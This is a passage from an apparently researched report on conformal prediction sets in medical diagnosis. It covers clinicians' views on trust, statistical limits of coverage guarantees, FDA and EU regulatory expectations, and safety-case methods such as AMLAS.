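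Clinical practice differs from these experiments in ways that could change the results. Participants had no medical history or examination to combine with the set, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the correct label appeared after every answer, so people could learn how reliable the sets were. A clinician may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis, or never get one. Specialists might be better at noticing when a set omits a possible diagnosis, but they also work under time pressure and see far fewer cases of the most dangerous diseases.

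Trials in which clinicians make diagnoses with conformal sets are hard to find. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested a related form of AI help. Clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with either conventional resources or a language model customised for collaboration, which gave its advice as a written discussion instead of a prediction set. Their scores were 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when they saw the model's opinion first (95% interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points higher when they saw it after forming their own (4.0 to 9.6). The difference between the two orders was not significant.

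Hullman and colleagues recommend experiments that compare people's actual choices with the choices they would make under each possible rule for using a set. In the X-ray example, a doctor who sees only the set and follows the cautious rule would drain neither patient's chest, while one who thinks effusion much more likely than infiltrate would drain both. A trial that also recorded the loss from each decision could show which rule clinicians follow and how much it harms their patients.

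## What clinicians say they want as evidence

Experiments with members of the public can show whether prediction sets help people decide, but not whether clinicians want them. For *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed four clinicians at a large hospital system before designing their software. The clinicians were a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow, and had 5 to 20 years of experience in medical imaging.

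The radiologist preferred labels such as "highly confident", "uncertain" and "non-diagnostic" to percentages, saying, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%." The neuroradiologist and the neurologist suggested that the software should hide low-confidence predictions in some settings. The fellow wanted dashboards that would show bias by age or race, and continual review to adjust thresholds as disease rates change.

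### Confirming a disease and excluding one

Lu and colleagues identified two uses for prediction sets from these interviews. One is to rule out a dangerous condition. Most strokes come from a clot, which doctors can dissolve with a drug, but the drug would make a bleed worse. Doctors therefore order a CT scan first to rule out bleeding, and software that reads the scan has to catch nearly every bleed, even if it raises more false alarms.

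The other use is to confirm critical conditions in an emergency department, so that the sickest patients are treated first. But the clinician who described this setting was thinking of software that picks out patients who are almost certainly normal, so that a doctor can send them home without waiting for the radiologist. Both clinical examples are therefore about excluding disease, and the researchers largely added the confirming use themselves.

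In the quoted remarks, no clinician asks for a mathematical guarantee. The researchers proposed conformal prediction as the answer, partly because a prediction set resembles a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that a doctor thinks could explain a patient's symptoms. But a doctor may list a condition because it is likely or because missing it would be dangerous, whereas a standard conformal set includes every condition whose score passes a threshold. In the earlier chest pain example, the set left out a heart attack, which many doctors would have listed first.

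### Equal coverage across skin tones

Lu and colleagues then tested prediction sets on 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases. The photographs show 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant, and carry labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 6 for the darkest. To equalise coverage, the researchers computed a separate threshold for each skin type. The gaps below are their averages over pairs of skin types:

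| Method | Coverage gap at 90% target | Set size gap at 90% target | Coverage gap at 50% target | Set size gap at 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 2.6 points | 3.9 conditions | 8.0 points | 0.2 conditions |
| Cumulative score, one threshold | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Cumulative score, threshold for each skin type | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| With a penalty for long sets, one threshold | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
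| With a penalty for long sets, threshold for each skin type | 2.2 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

At the 90% target, separate thresholds barely narrowed the gap in coverage but more than doubled the gap in set size. (The printed formula divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. If the researchers used it as printed, the true average gaps are less than half those reported, but the comparison between methods still holds.) Sets were longest for the lightest and darkest skin. The researchers suggest this is because malignant conditions are more common in the photographs of light skin, while the darkest type makes up only about 4% of the collection. People make poorer use of long sets, so equal coverage could still leave dermatologists with less help for these patients.

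The researchers also scored the sets for the two clinical uses, confirming and excluding cancer. For confirming, they counted how many photographs of malignant lesions had sets that included the right condition. For excluding, they counted how many of the other photographs had sets that listed no malignant condition. All the methods did about equally well at the 90% target. The second count measures how many harmless lesions the software clears. It doesn't measure how often the set for a malignant lesion lists nothing malignant, which is the danger in excluding cancer. The first count is closer to what a doctor checking for a bleed would need.

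Their argument that separately calibrated sets better describe each group's uncertainty is weak. It relies on set size correlating less closely with other measures of uncertainty. By that reasoning, the uncalibrated method would be best at the 50% target, where its set size had a correlation of 0.34 with one such measure, compared with 0.86 for the separately calibrated sets.

### "Are you sure?"

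In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a 2023 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that developers have been wrong to optimise for accuracy over a population, which hides differences that matter in medicine. Women with a heart attack, for instance, have different symptoms from men, and a drug that saves one patient may seriously harm another. When a patient asks "Are you sure?", a model that is accurate on average can't consistently give a reliable answer.

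They add that uncertainty can improve care. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produced so many false alarms that some hospitals switched the alerts off. Doctors also had trouble telling the virus from a bacterial infection. One analysis found that about 75% of COVID-19 patients received antibiotics, although only 8.6% also had a bacterial infection. This uncertainty led researchers to look for blood markers that could tell the two apart.

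They propose conformal prediction, which they say turns a rough, population-level notion of uncertainty into a rigorous assessment for each individual. A patient with a headache would get a personal shortlist of possible causes instead of the single answer "migraine". The list would be long if the model's prediction was uncertain or overconfident, and short if good evidence supported a confident prediction.

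Hullman agrees that clinical AI should convey uncertainty but objects to this description of the method. The software builds the list from the patient's own data, but its 90% figure is an average over patients, as accuracy is. The claim about overconfidence has the same flaw, because a model that is overconfident only about a rare kind of headache can give patients who have it a short list that is wrong.

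This is the first of four misreadings that Hullman has found in papers on medical uses of conformal prediction. Another concerns the score, which measures how badly a diagnosis fits what the model has learned. Some authors write as if it measured how unusual a new patient is, which would let it detect distribution shift. But if a model assigns 99% to effusion on a film from an unfamiliar scanner, the score for effusion is 0.01, which looks ordinary.

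Other authors present the methods for handling distribution shift as if these methods needed no assumptions of their own. The last misreading comes from critics who reject conformal prediction because its coverage is only an average, and overlook the versions that guarantee coverage for each disease or patient group.

All four people who wrote the commentary have since accepted the main point. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with others, emphasises that the guarantee is only marginal and lists guarantees for specific individuals among the field's unsolved problems. Their original argument, that clinicians should be told how uncertain a prediction is, does not depend on conformal prediction. Riley, Martin and colleagues similarly argue that models that estimate a patient's risk should show how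 uncertain the estimate is, since most give only a single figure.

### What makes clinicians trust a diagnostic AI

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists from hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had experience with AI. They counted how many mentioned each influence on their trust or willingness to use a system:

| Influence | Radiologists, out of 18 |
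|---|---|
| Time saved | 18 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 |
| The institution behind the system | 16 |
| Statistics, large trials or peer-reviewed publications | 11 |
| Colleagues' opinions | 10 |
| Clinicians' involvement in development or testing | 10 |
| Transparency | 9 |
| Knowing which patients were in the training data | 9 |

The interviewers had a list of topics to cover, so the counts are not a ranking. The radiologists used "accuracy" to mean few false positives and false negatives, and "reliability" to mean consistent results across cases, scanners and protocols. Two said that a reputable institution might persuade them to try a system, but that they would adopt it only if it proved accurate.

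Doctors elsewhere also ask for test results. A primary care doctor quoted in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* wanted the software to meet the same standards as any other investigation, with a stated sensitivity, specificity and reference standard. The physicians interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues asked for error rates, reproducibility and clinical studies. Participants in *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a study of 41 Austrian physicians, said they would need guideline recommendations and scientific evidence to trust AI more.

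Published results from other hospitals may not be enough to convince clinicians. A senior cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* would not fully trust a system without evidence that it "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". Radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted scientific validation, an assessment by an independent body and their own trial of the software on thousands of mammograms. Even then they would not trust it completely, and one worried that the independent body might be corrupt.

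A coverage guarantee cannot meet this demand by itself, because it assumes that local patients resemble the calibration cases, and these doctors doubt that. Recalibrating on local cases would help, but the doctors would still not see the system's mistakes unless someone also tested it.

Clinicians also want to know where a system fails. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, each with four years' experience of AI for chest X-rays, and 10 AI experts. Besides overall accuracy, one radiologist wanted to know "the range of what it's good and not good at". Several had learned this by using the software. They knew, for example, that it repeatedly mistook nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease, which they could not have learned from a coverage figure.

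Of the things clinicians ask for, stated confidence is the closest to a prediction set. The Thai radiologists considered confidence levels essential, along with heatmaps that mark suspicious areas, and some wanted to know how the software calculates its confidence. Clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* thought the software would need to notify them when not to trust it, based on its uncertainty. They would also use the model in future only with evidence that it was valid.

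Showing uncertainty can raise trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines on MRI scans. They rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 with the uncertainty shown and 3.2 without it, and the increase was larger among junior doctors, from 2.8 to 3.7. Higher trust is an improvement only if the outlines are accurate enough to justify it, and these ratings don't measure accuracy.

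Some evidence suggests that clinicians want explanations instead. Most of the 19 clinicians surveyed in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* considered explainability the most important factor in trustworthiness, ahead of large datasets for training and validation. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. While 75% would trust AI with a stable patient on a ward, only 44% would trust it with a critically ill one. Most of these clinicians had never used AI in practice, and the patients were hypothetical.

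### Why a negative result is harder to trust

Clinicians seem to want more reassurance when software finds nothing. Of the 56 respondents in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use of an AI-Generated Fracture Algorithm Tool*, 54 felt more confident when the software detected a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it did not. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 heart doctors and 20 patients for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*. Many in both groups doubted that a low computed likelihood of disease would reassure patients enough to go without a scan.

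A guarantee for each disease addresses part of this concern, because it limits how many fractures the software misses. A doctor looking at a negative result also needs to know what share of cleared patients have a fracture. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a fracture and the software covers 99% of them, so it clears two by mistake. If it also clears 480 of the 800 patients without a fracture, 2 of 482 negative results are wrong, or 0.4%. If it clears 40 of the 800, 2 of 42 are wrong, or 4.8%. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so the doctor can find out which one applies only from a test of the software.

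### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation of how it works. In his view, when knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that a method gives accurate results matters more than explaining how it produces them. He thinks regulators and hospitals should require careful validation for a specific task.

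This argument counts against the clinicians who rank explainability first. It does not count directly against coverage guarantees, because the theorem behind them applies to any model and does not explain how the model reads an X-ray.

Clinical trials also depend on a theorem. Researchers assign patients to groups at random, so if the drug has no effect, the groups are exchangeable and the probability of a misleading difference between them can be calculated without knowing how the drug works. Doctors who accept aspirin on trial results are therefore already relying on a statistical guarantee. But a hospital that calibrates software on last year's patients has no random assignment to make next year's patients exchangeable with them, and can only assume that they will be.

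London's reasoning counts against accepting a guarantee in place of a test. Doctors want trials because a plausible theory of how a drug works may turn out to be wrong. The coverage theorem is not in doubt, but its assumption about a given hospital could also be wrong, and the remedy is again to check the results.

The comparison with drugs has limits, because a new scanner can change how diagnostic software performs overnight but has no such effect on a drug. Several radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues compared AI to MRI and CT scanners, whose physics they understand well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. Neither evidence of past accuracy nor a coverage theorem gives them the ability to recognise when an AI system has gone wrong.

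### A choice that researchers have not offered clinicians

No published study appears to have asked clinicians to choose between a coverage guarantee and a test result. In interviews and surveys, clinicians mostly say they want empirical evidence, so these studies do not support the idea that they value guarantees above tests. The studies also do not show that clinicians value tests above guarantees, because those who have never heard of a coverage theorem are unlikely to ask for one. The samples are also small, and many participants were volunteers with an interest in AI.

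A simple experiment could compare coverage guarantees with test results directly. Researchers would describe the same software to three randomly assigned groups of clinicians. They would tell one group that the software's prediction sets have guaranteed coverage of 90% if local patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases, another that the sets included the correct diagnosis for 912 of 1,000 patients at three other hospitals, and the third group both. They could then ask the clinicians whether they would use the software and what further evidence they would want first.

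## What regulators ask for

Before clinicians can choose a diagnostic system, its manufacturer usually has to satisfy a regulator. In the United States this is the FDA, which reviews diagnostic software as a medical device. Depending on the product, the manufacturer has to show either substantial equivalence to a device already on the market or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that the FDA exempted some wellness features and clinical decision support tools from this review in early 2026.

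FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft guidance, 7 January 2025) gives the most detailed account of the evidence that reviewers want. Even a final version would not be binding. FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version of the draft guidance on the B-list, which is for documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, director of FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, told a conference that the agency was still looking at comments on the draft and planned to finish it, according to MedTech Dive. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, is already final.

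### Where a coverage guarantee fits in an application

A manufacturer could include a coverage guarantee in its application, but the theorem bears on only some of the evidence that FDA describes in the draft:

| What FDA recommends | What a coverage guarantee contributes |
|---|---|
| Performance estimates with confidence intervals | A lower limit on coverage, but no figure for accuracy or set size |
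| Test data independent of development | Nothing |
| Results for patient groups, sites and equipment | A limit for groups with their own calibration |
| An explanation of thresholds and output calibration | Most of the answer |
| Evidence that users understand the output | Nothing |
| A monitoring plan, for some devices | A target to compare with observed coverage |

US device regulations define validation as confirmation "by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a device can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. AI researchers often use the word for tuning a model, and FDA asks manufacturers to avoid that usage in their applications.

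FDA would probably not count conformal calibration as validation. The agency treats choosing thresholds and calibrating outputs as part of developing the model, and asks manufacturers to explain how they did both. It also asks them to keep the test cases from the developers and, in general, to take those cases from sites not used in development. If the calibration sample counts as development data, a manufacturer cannot also present it as test data. The manufacturer then has to collect a separate test sample, so calibration loses most of its advantage in using scarce labels.

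Testing at other sites also tests the theorem's assumption of exchangeability. A guarantee calibrated at one hospital applies to patients who are exchangeable with that hospital's patients, and FDA recommends testing on people for whom this is most doubtful, because a model can learn features of a site that are unrelated to disease. In photographs of skin, for instance, a ruler may appear beside the melanomas but not beside the harmless moles. A calibration sample from the same clinic would contain the same pattern, so it would not reveal that the model was relying on the ruler.

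FDA considers a single site generally inadequate and gives at least three geographically diverse clinical sites in the United States as an example of what may be appropriate. Suppose a manufacturer tests its prediction sets on 300 patients at each of three hospitals, and 276, 273 and 246 of the sets contain the right diagnosis. Pooled coverage is 88.3%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 90%, so the result is just compatible with a 90% guarantee. But coverage at the third hospital is only 82%, with an interval of about 77% to 86%, and this failure is visible only in the results by site.

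Three sites is still a small sample. If the software failed at one in five hospitals, a random selection of three would include no failing hospital 51% of the time. Testing more patients at the same three sites would not change that figure.

Manufacturers who use data from other countries have to explain how the patients and medical practice there compare with those in the United States. Eniolade's kidney models failed in Boston, which shows why a regulator would ask for this comparison, although missing inputs probably caused much of the failure.

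FDA lists performance measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, each with a confidence interval. Predictive values would show what share of patients cleared of disease are actually ill, which a coverage guarantee for each disease does not show.

### Claims about groups of patients

The FDA recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, because good performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others. Each group needs only enough patients for its results to be meaningful, unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group, in which case the test needs to be large enough to support the claim statistically.

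This matters for developers who calibrate separately for each group to equalise coverage. A statement that coverage is at least 90% for each of six skin types looks like six specific claims. If the manufacturer tests 200 patients of one skin type, the results support the claim for that type with 95% confidence only if at most 12 prediction sets omit the right diagnosis.

A system with true coverage of exactly 90% in that group would pass only about 3% of the time. To support a claim of at least 90% in an independent test, the developer therefore has to calibrate for higher coverage. If true coverage is 95%, the system passes about 80% of the time in one group, but it passes in all six groups only about a quarter of the time, even with 1,200 patients in total. Calibrating for higher coverage also makes the sets longer.

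A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the theorem makes such tests unnecessary, even though FDA permits alternative approaches. Reviewers have to judge the device in its intended population. The theorem applies to that population only under the assumption of exchangeability, which only data from those patients can support. The theorem also does not show that the sets are short enough for the device to be effective.

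### Stated uncertainty and the people who read it

In its recommendations on performance validation, FDA says information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs is important because it helps reviewers interpret those outputs. If no statute, regulation or other guidance specifies how to provide this information, the agency suggests studies of repeatability, which is agreement between results under the same conditions, and reproducibility, which is agreement when something such as the operator or scanner changes.

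Neither of these is the same as coverage. Software that returned "infiltrate" for ten successive X-rays of a patient with an effusion would be perfectly repeatable but wrong every time. Prediction sets can also reach their target coverage and still be unstable, as in the photograph experiments by Shanmugam and colleagues. A repeatability study might reveal this instability, which a coverage figure does not show.

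FDA's scientists are studying the kind of uncertainty that prediction sets express. *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the agency's research programme to quantify uncertainty, convey it to users where applicable, and measure its effect on them. FDA expects these outputs to help clinicians make more informed decisions "when adequately validated". It wants reviewers to be able to assess whether stated uncertainty is calibrated, and does not treat the method behind it as sufficient. The research programme does not require manufacturers to report uncertainty.

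The same programme addresses uncertain labels. Experts may disagree about the diagnoses developers use to test a device, and this disagreement carries over into the device's output. In the draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they established the correct diagnosis, how uncertain it is and how much clinicians differ. To follow this recommendation, a manufacturer of cervical smear software would have to disclose the kind of disagreement that Hagos and colleagues found, which coverage of the majority label does not measure.

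The tests FDA wants depend on who makes the decision. For software that works largely alone, FDA may emphasize the software's own accuracy. For imaging software that assists a doctor, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. FDA cites a principle on "the performance of the Human-AI Team" from a set it published in 2021 with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

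A product that shows radiologists "effusion or infiltrate" would be an aid of this kind. Its manufacturer would have to find out whether radiologists diagnose more patients correctly with the sets than without them. Existing research would be of little help, because the main experiments with conformal sets tested members of the public on everyday tasks.

FDA also recommends showing that the intended users consistently understand, interpret and apply the information they receive. For prediction sets, a test could include questions that expose the common misreadings. It could check whether doctors know that a set with one diagnosis may be wrong more than one time in ten at 90% coverage, and that a heart attack can be missing from the set and still be likely enough to justify a blood test. If many doctors don't know this, the manufacturer has to change the display or the instructions, even if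 the coverage theorem is correct.

### Recalibration and monitoring

A hospital that recalibrates a product on its own patients changes the threshold and therefore the diagnoses. FDA asks manufacturers to describe any calibration that users must regularly perform to maintain performance, including when to do it and how to tell that it has gone wrong. This request is for AI devices in general, but it would suit local recalibration. FDA also asks about differences between the tested version and the version on sale, and objects to changes made in response to test results without its agreement.

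Recalibration could be covered by a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies future modifications and FDA authorises them in advance, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one. The plan might require every hospital to label 1,000 consecutive cases, set the threshold at the 916th smallest score, leave the model unchanged and check the result on separate patients. The theorem would help because it shows in advance what this procedure achieves if the local cases resemble future patients, but FDA would still have to accept the plan.

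FDA's draft guidance makes recommendations on monitoring because testing before release may not control every risk. A monitoring plan would cover changes in performance and their possible causes, such as new patient groups, different disease rates or faulty input data. FDA generally doesn't require a plan for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing product. It may require one for new types of device, and can make one a condition of approval for devices that need the fullest review.

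FDA has also acknowledged that its usual evidence has limits. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the agency, in a request for comments, noted that manufacturers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks. These evaluations provide a baseline, but they were not designed to predict how devices behave in changing conditions.

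Many authorised devices have less evidence behind them than the draft describes. Coleman (2026), writing for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, cites research showing that many devices lack robust evaluations of clinical performance. Coleman also cites a 2025 study in which AI devices without validation were more likely to be recalled. Skipping validation may not cause the recalls, since companies that skip it may also be less careful in other ways. Still, these findings show that FDA authorisation alone is weak evidence that anyone has tested a product thoroughly in patients.

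### The discussion paper on generative AI

Software that writes free text has more possible inputs and outputs than anyone could test. FDA addressed this problem in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper does not propose policy changes or set expectations for the evidence in future applications. FDA also leaves open whether existing law would permit the approaches it discusses.

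In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes two axes on which FDA might place a product's risk. The first is what the software does, which ranges from providing information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers with FDA applications, gives examples from the FDA's paper. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries a low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a high risk, even though both outputs are only information. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that independently ordered clot-dissolving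 treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive output would not lower its rank.

A product's prediction sets could fall at different points on the first axis for different patients. A set that contains only "bleed" pushes a doctor towards action more strongly than a set of five possible causes of headache. A manufacturer would probably have to justify its product's place on the grid by the outputs that push doctors most strongly towards action. The theorem guarantees coverage only on average, so it doesn't establish how accurate those particular outputs are.

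Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that evaluation before release would have two stages, which FDA compares to doctors' exams and supervised practice. The manufacturer would first benchmark the finished product on standard sets of test cases. According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten areas to test, one of which covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.

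A product would also fail if it were too cautious. FDA regards sending every patient to an emergency department as harmful, and a product that refused too many legitimate requests would fail. These criteria would reject the free-text equivalent of a predictor that lists every diagnosis, which would pass if the only criterion were a limit on wrong answers.

Because benchmarks can miss problems with users, workflow or patients, the manufacturer would then seek clinical confirmation. Lenz names five methods, and not every product would need the most demanding one. The right-hand column applies them to prediction sets:

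| Method | What happens | What it could show about prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software runs on stored data from real patients | Coverage and set size in past patients |
| Shadow deployment | The software runs during normal care, but clinicians do not see its output | Coverage in current patients at that hospital |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Whether the right diagnosis survives different ways of describing symptoms |
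| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output on real cases | Whether the listed diagnoses are reasonable |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Whether decisions and outcomes improve |

Shadow deployment would be a good test of a coverage guarantee. It uses the hospital's current patients and equipment, so it can reveal a failure of exchangeability before the output affects anyone's care. Because doctors never see the prediction sets, it cannot show how they would use them.

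For free text without a single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It would allow a language model to judge the output if the model met the same expectations of independence as a human expert. Coverage guarantees for free text also depend on judging the output, so a manufacturer would have to test the model judge against human experts before relying on such a guarantee.

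Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that when a manufacturer builds its product on another company's language model, FDA would evaluate the finished device. FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates of the underlying model. Developers of such models could give FDA confidential information about them in a voluntary file, though Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorise the model for any medical use.

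A model update can also invalidate a coverage guarantee, even if the patient population stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model, the manufacturer has to run the calibration cases again.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

Under the paper's most contested proposal, FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before authorisation if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs and checking for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links the proposal to the difficulty of fully evaluating open-ended and adaptive systems in advance.

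Suppose a manufacturer tests its prediction sets on 100 patients before release, and 90 of the sets contain the right diagnosis. True coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Following 2,000 patients after release would narrow the uncertainty to less than two percentage points either way. But if coverage turned out to be 85%, about 300 of those patients would have received a set without the right diagnosis, 100 more than at 90% coverage.

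The trade also depends on confirming the diagnoses, which can take years in cancer screening and may never happen for patients the software clears. Repeating a benchmark avoids the delay, but it only shows whether the software has changed and gives no information about new kinds of patient.

Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product in one population, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. It also says the change would save manufacturers money, so its clients have a stake in the outcome. The first argument is sound, since no test before release can cover future scanners and patients. But it is a reason to add monitoring, not to do less testing beforehand for failures that a study could have found.

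Lenz doubts that much will change. FDA has said in guidance on weighing benefits and risks that data gathered after release might settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this. She also objects that the agency discusses performance standards without explaining how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for software whose outputs vary. Such criteria can be simpler for prediction sets than for a page of advice. A manufacturer can commit in advance to, say, at least 90% coverage with an average of no more than 1.5 diagnoses per set, and anyone can check whether the product meets both limits.

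Lawyers at Covington see no sign that FDA intends to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. They note that FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, and say formal guidance may be months or years away. FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

Comments on the paper were due by 19 October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and developers of the underlying models, replied that day in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two axes to plan evidence and manage risk, but opposes using them to decide a product's legal class or route to market. It wants clear criteria and worked examples because two manufacturers might otherwise place the same product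 differently. It also fears that small differences in placement could lead to very different burdens.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also rejects the comparison with a doctor's competence. It wants manufacturers to test specific clinical tasks and identify where a system performs reliably, where it does not and what uncertainties remain. One of the Thai radiologists asked for something similar. Despite its commercial interests, the Chamber is asking for test results that are more specific than an overall benchmark score and far more specific than marginal coverage.

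The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, takes a similar general position. In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, it calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

### European rules

In some texts, European regulators come closer to asking for stated uncertainty. Annex 22 is a proposed addition to the European Union's manufacturing rules for medicines. In its consultation draft of July 2025, the European Commission asked drug manufacturers to check that an AI system logs a confidence score for each classification. It also asked them to consider having the system return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer when the score is very low.

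The annex applies to drug factories, not diagnosis, but some diagnostic software already gives the same kind of output, including the product in the German breast screening programme. A rule based on confidence scores does not by itself limit how often the remaining answers are wrong, because the scores need not be calibrated probabilities. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, goes further and recommends calibrated uncertainty, but it has no legal force.

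The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it automatically and override it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

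A prediction set could help with oversight because it shows the doctor alternatives. It could also encourage the automatic reliance that the law is meant to prevent, as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests. A provider would need to observe clinicians using the sets to find out which effect is stronger.

The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to state the limits of accuracy of diagnostic devices and to support their claims with a clinical evaluation, normally based on clinical data. If clinical data are not appropriate for a device, the manufacturer can rely on non-clinical testing, including performance evaluation and bench testing, but must justify this exception and show that the testing is adequate. A coverage theorem could help explain why a threshold should work, but even under the exception the manufacturer would still have to test the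 software and report the results.

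## The safety case for acting on a calibrated uncertainty

A regulator decides whether a manufacturer may sell diagnostic software. A hospital that buys it must still decide what the software may do without a human check, such as sending patients home. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

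### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. For example, an imaginary programme might use software to check photographs of the retinas of people with diabetes for damage that threatens their sight. Its main claim is that people whom the software clears can safely wait until their next screening without a human grader looking at their photographs. This claim depends on smaller ones, such as that the software rarely clears a damaged retina and that graders have time to read the photographs it does not clear. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. It can fail even if all the evidence is sound, because a perfect test result from one type of camera, for instance, is weak evidence of how the software will perform in a clinic that uses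 another.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building such cases at the University of York, and Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, published a journal version. AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. For the eye programme, they would look like this:

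1. Scoping: the developers describe the programme, its hazards and the software's part in them.
2. Requirements: they turn "few people with damage go home untreated" into a measurable target, such as clearing at most 2% of damaged retinas.
3. Data: they show that the photographs represent the programme's patients and cameras.
4. Learning: they justify the choice of model and the way they trained it.
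5. Verification: they test the model against the requirements on separate data.
6. Deployment: they show that the model still meets the requirements inside the working system, and plan for its errors.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 paper, applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. It counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces and presents the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its supporting argument and evidence. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations for medicine. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. A coverage guarantee could support a performance requirement, but only if separate evidence supports the assumption of exchangeability.

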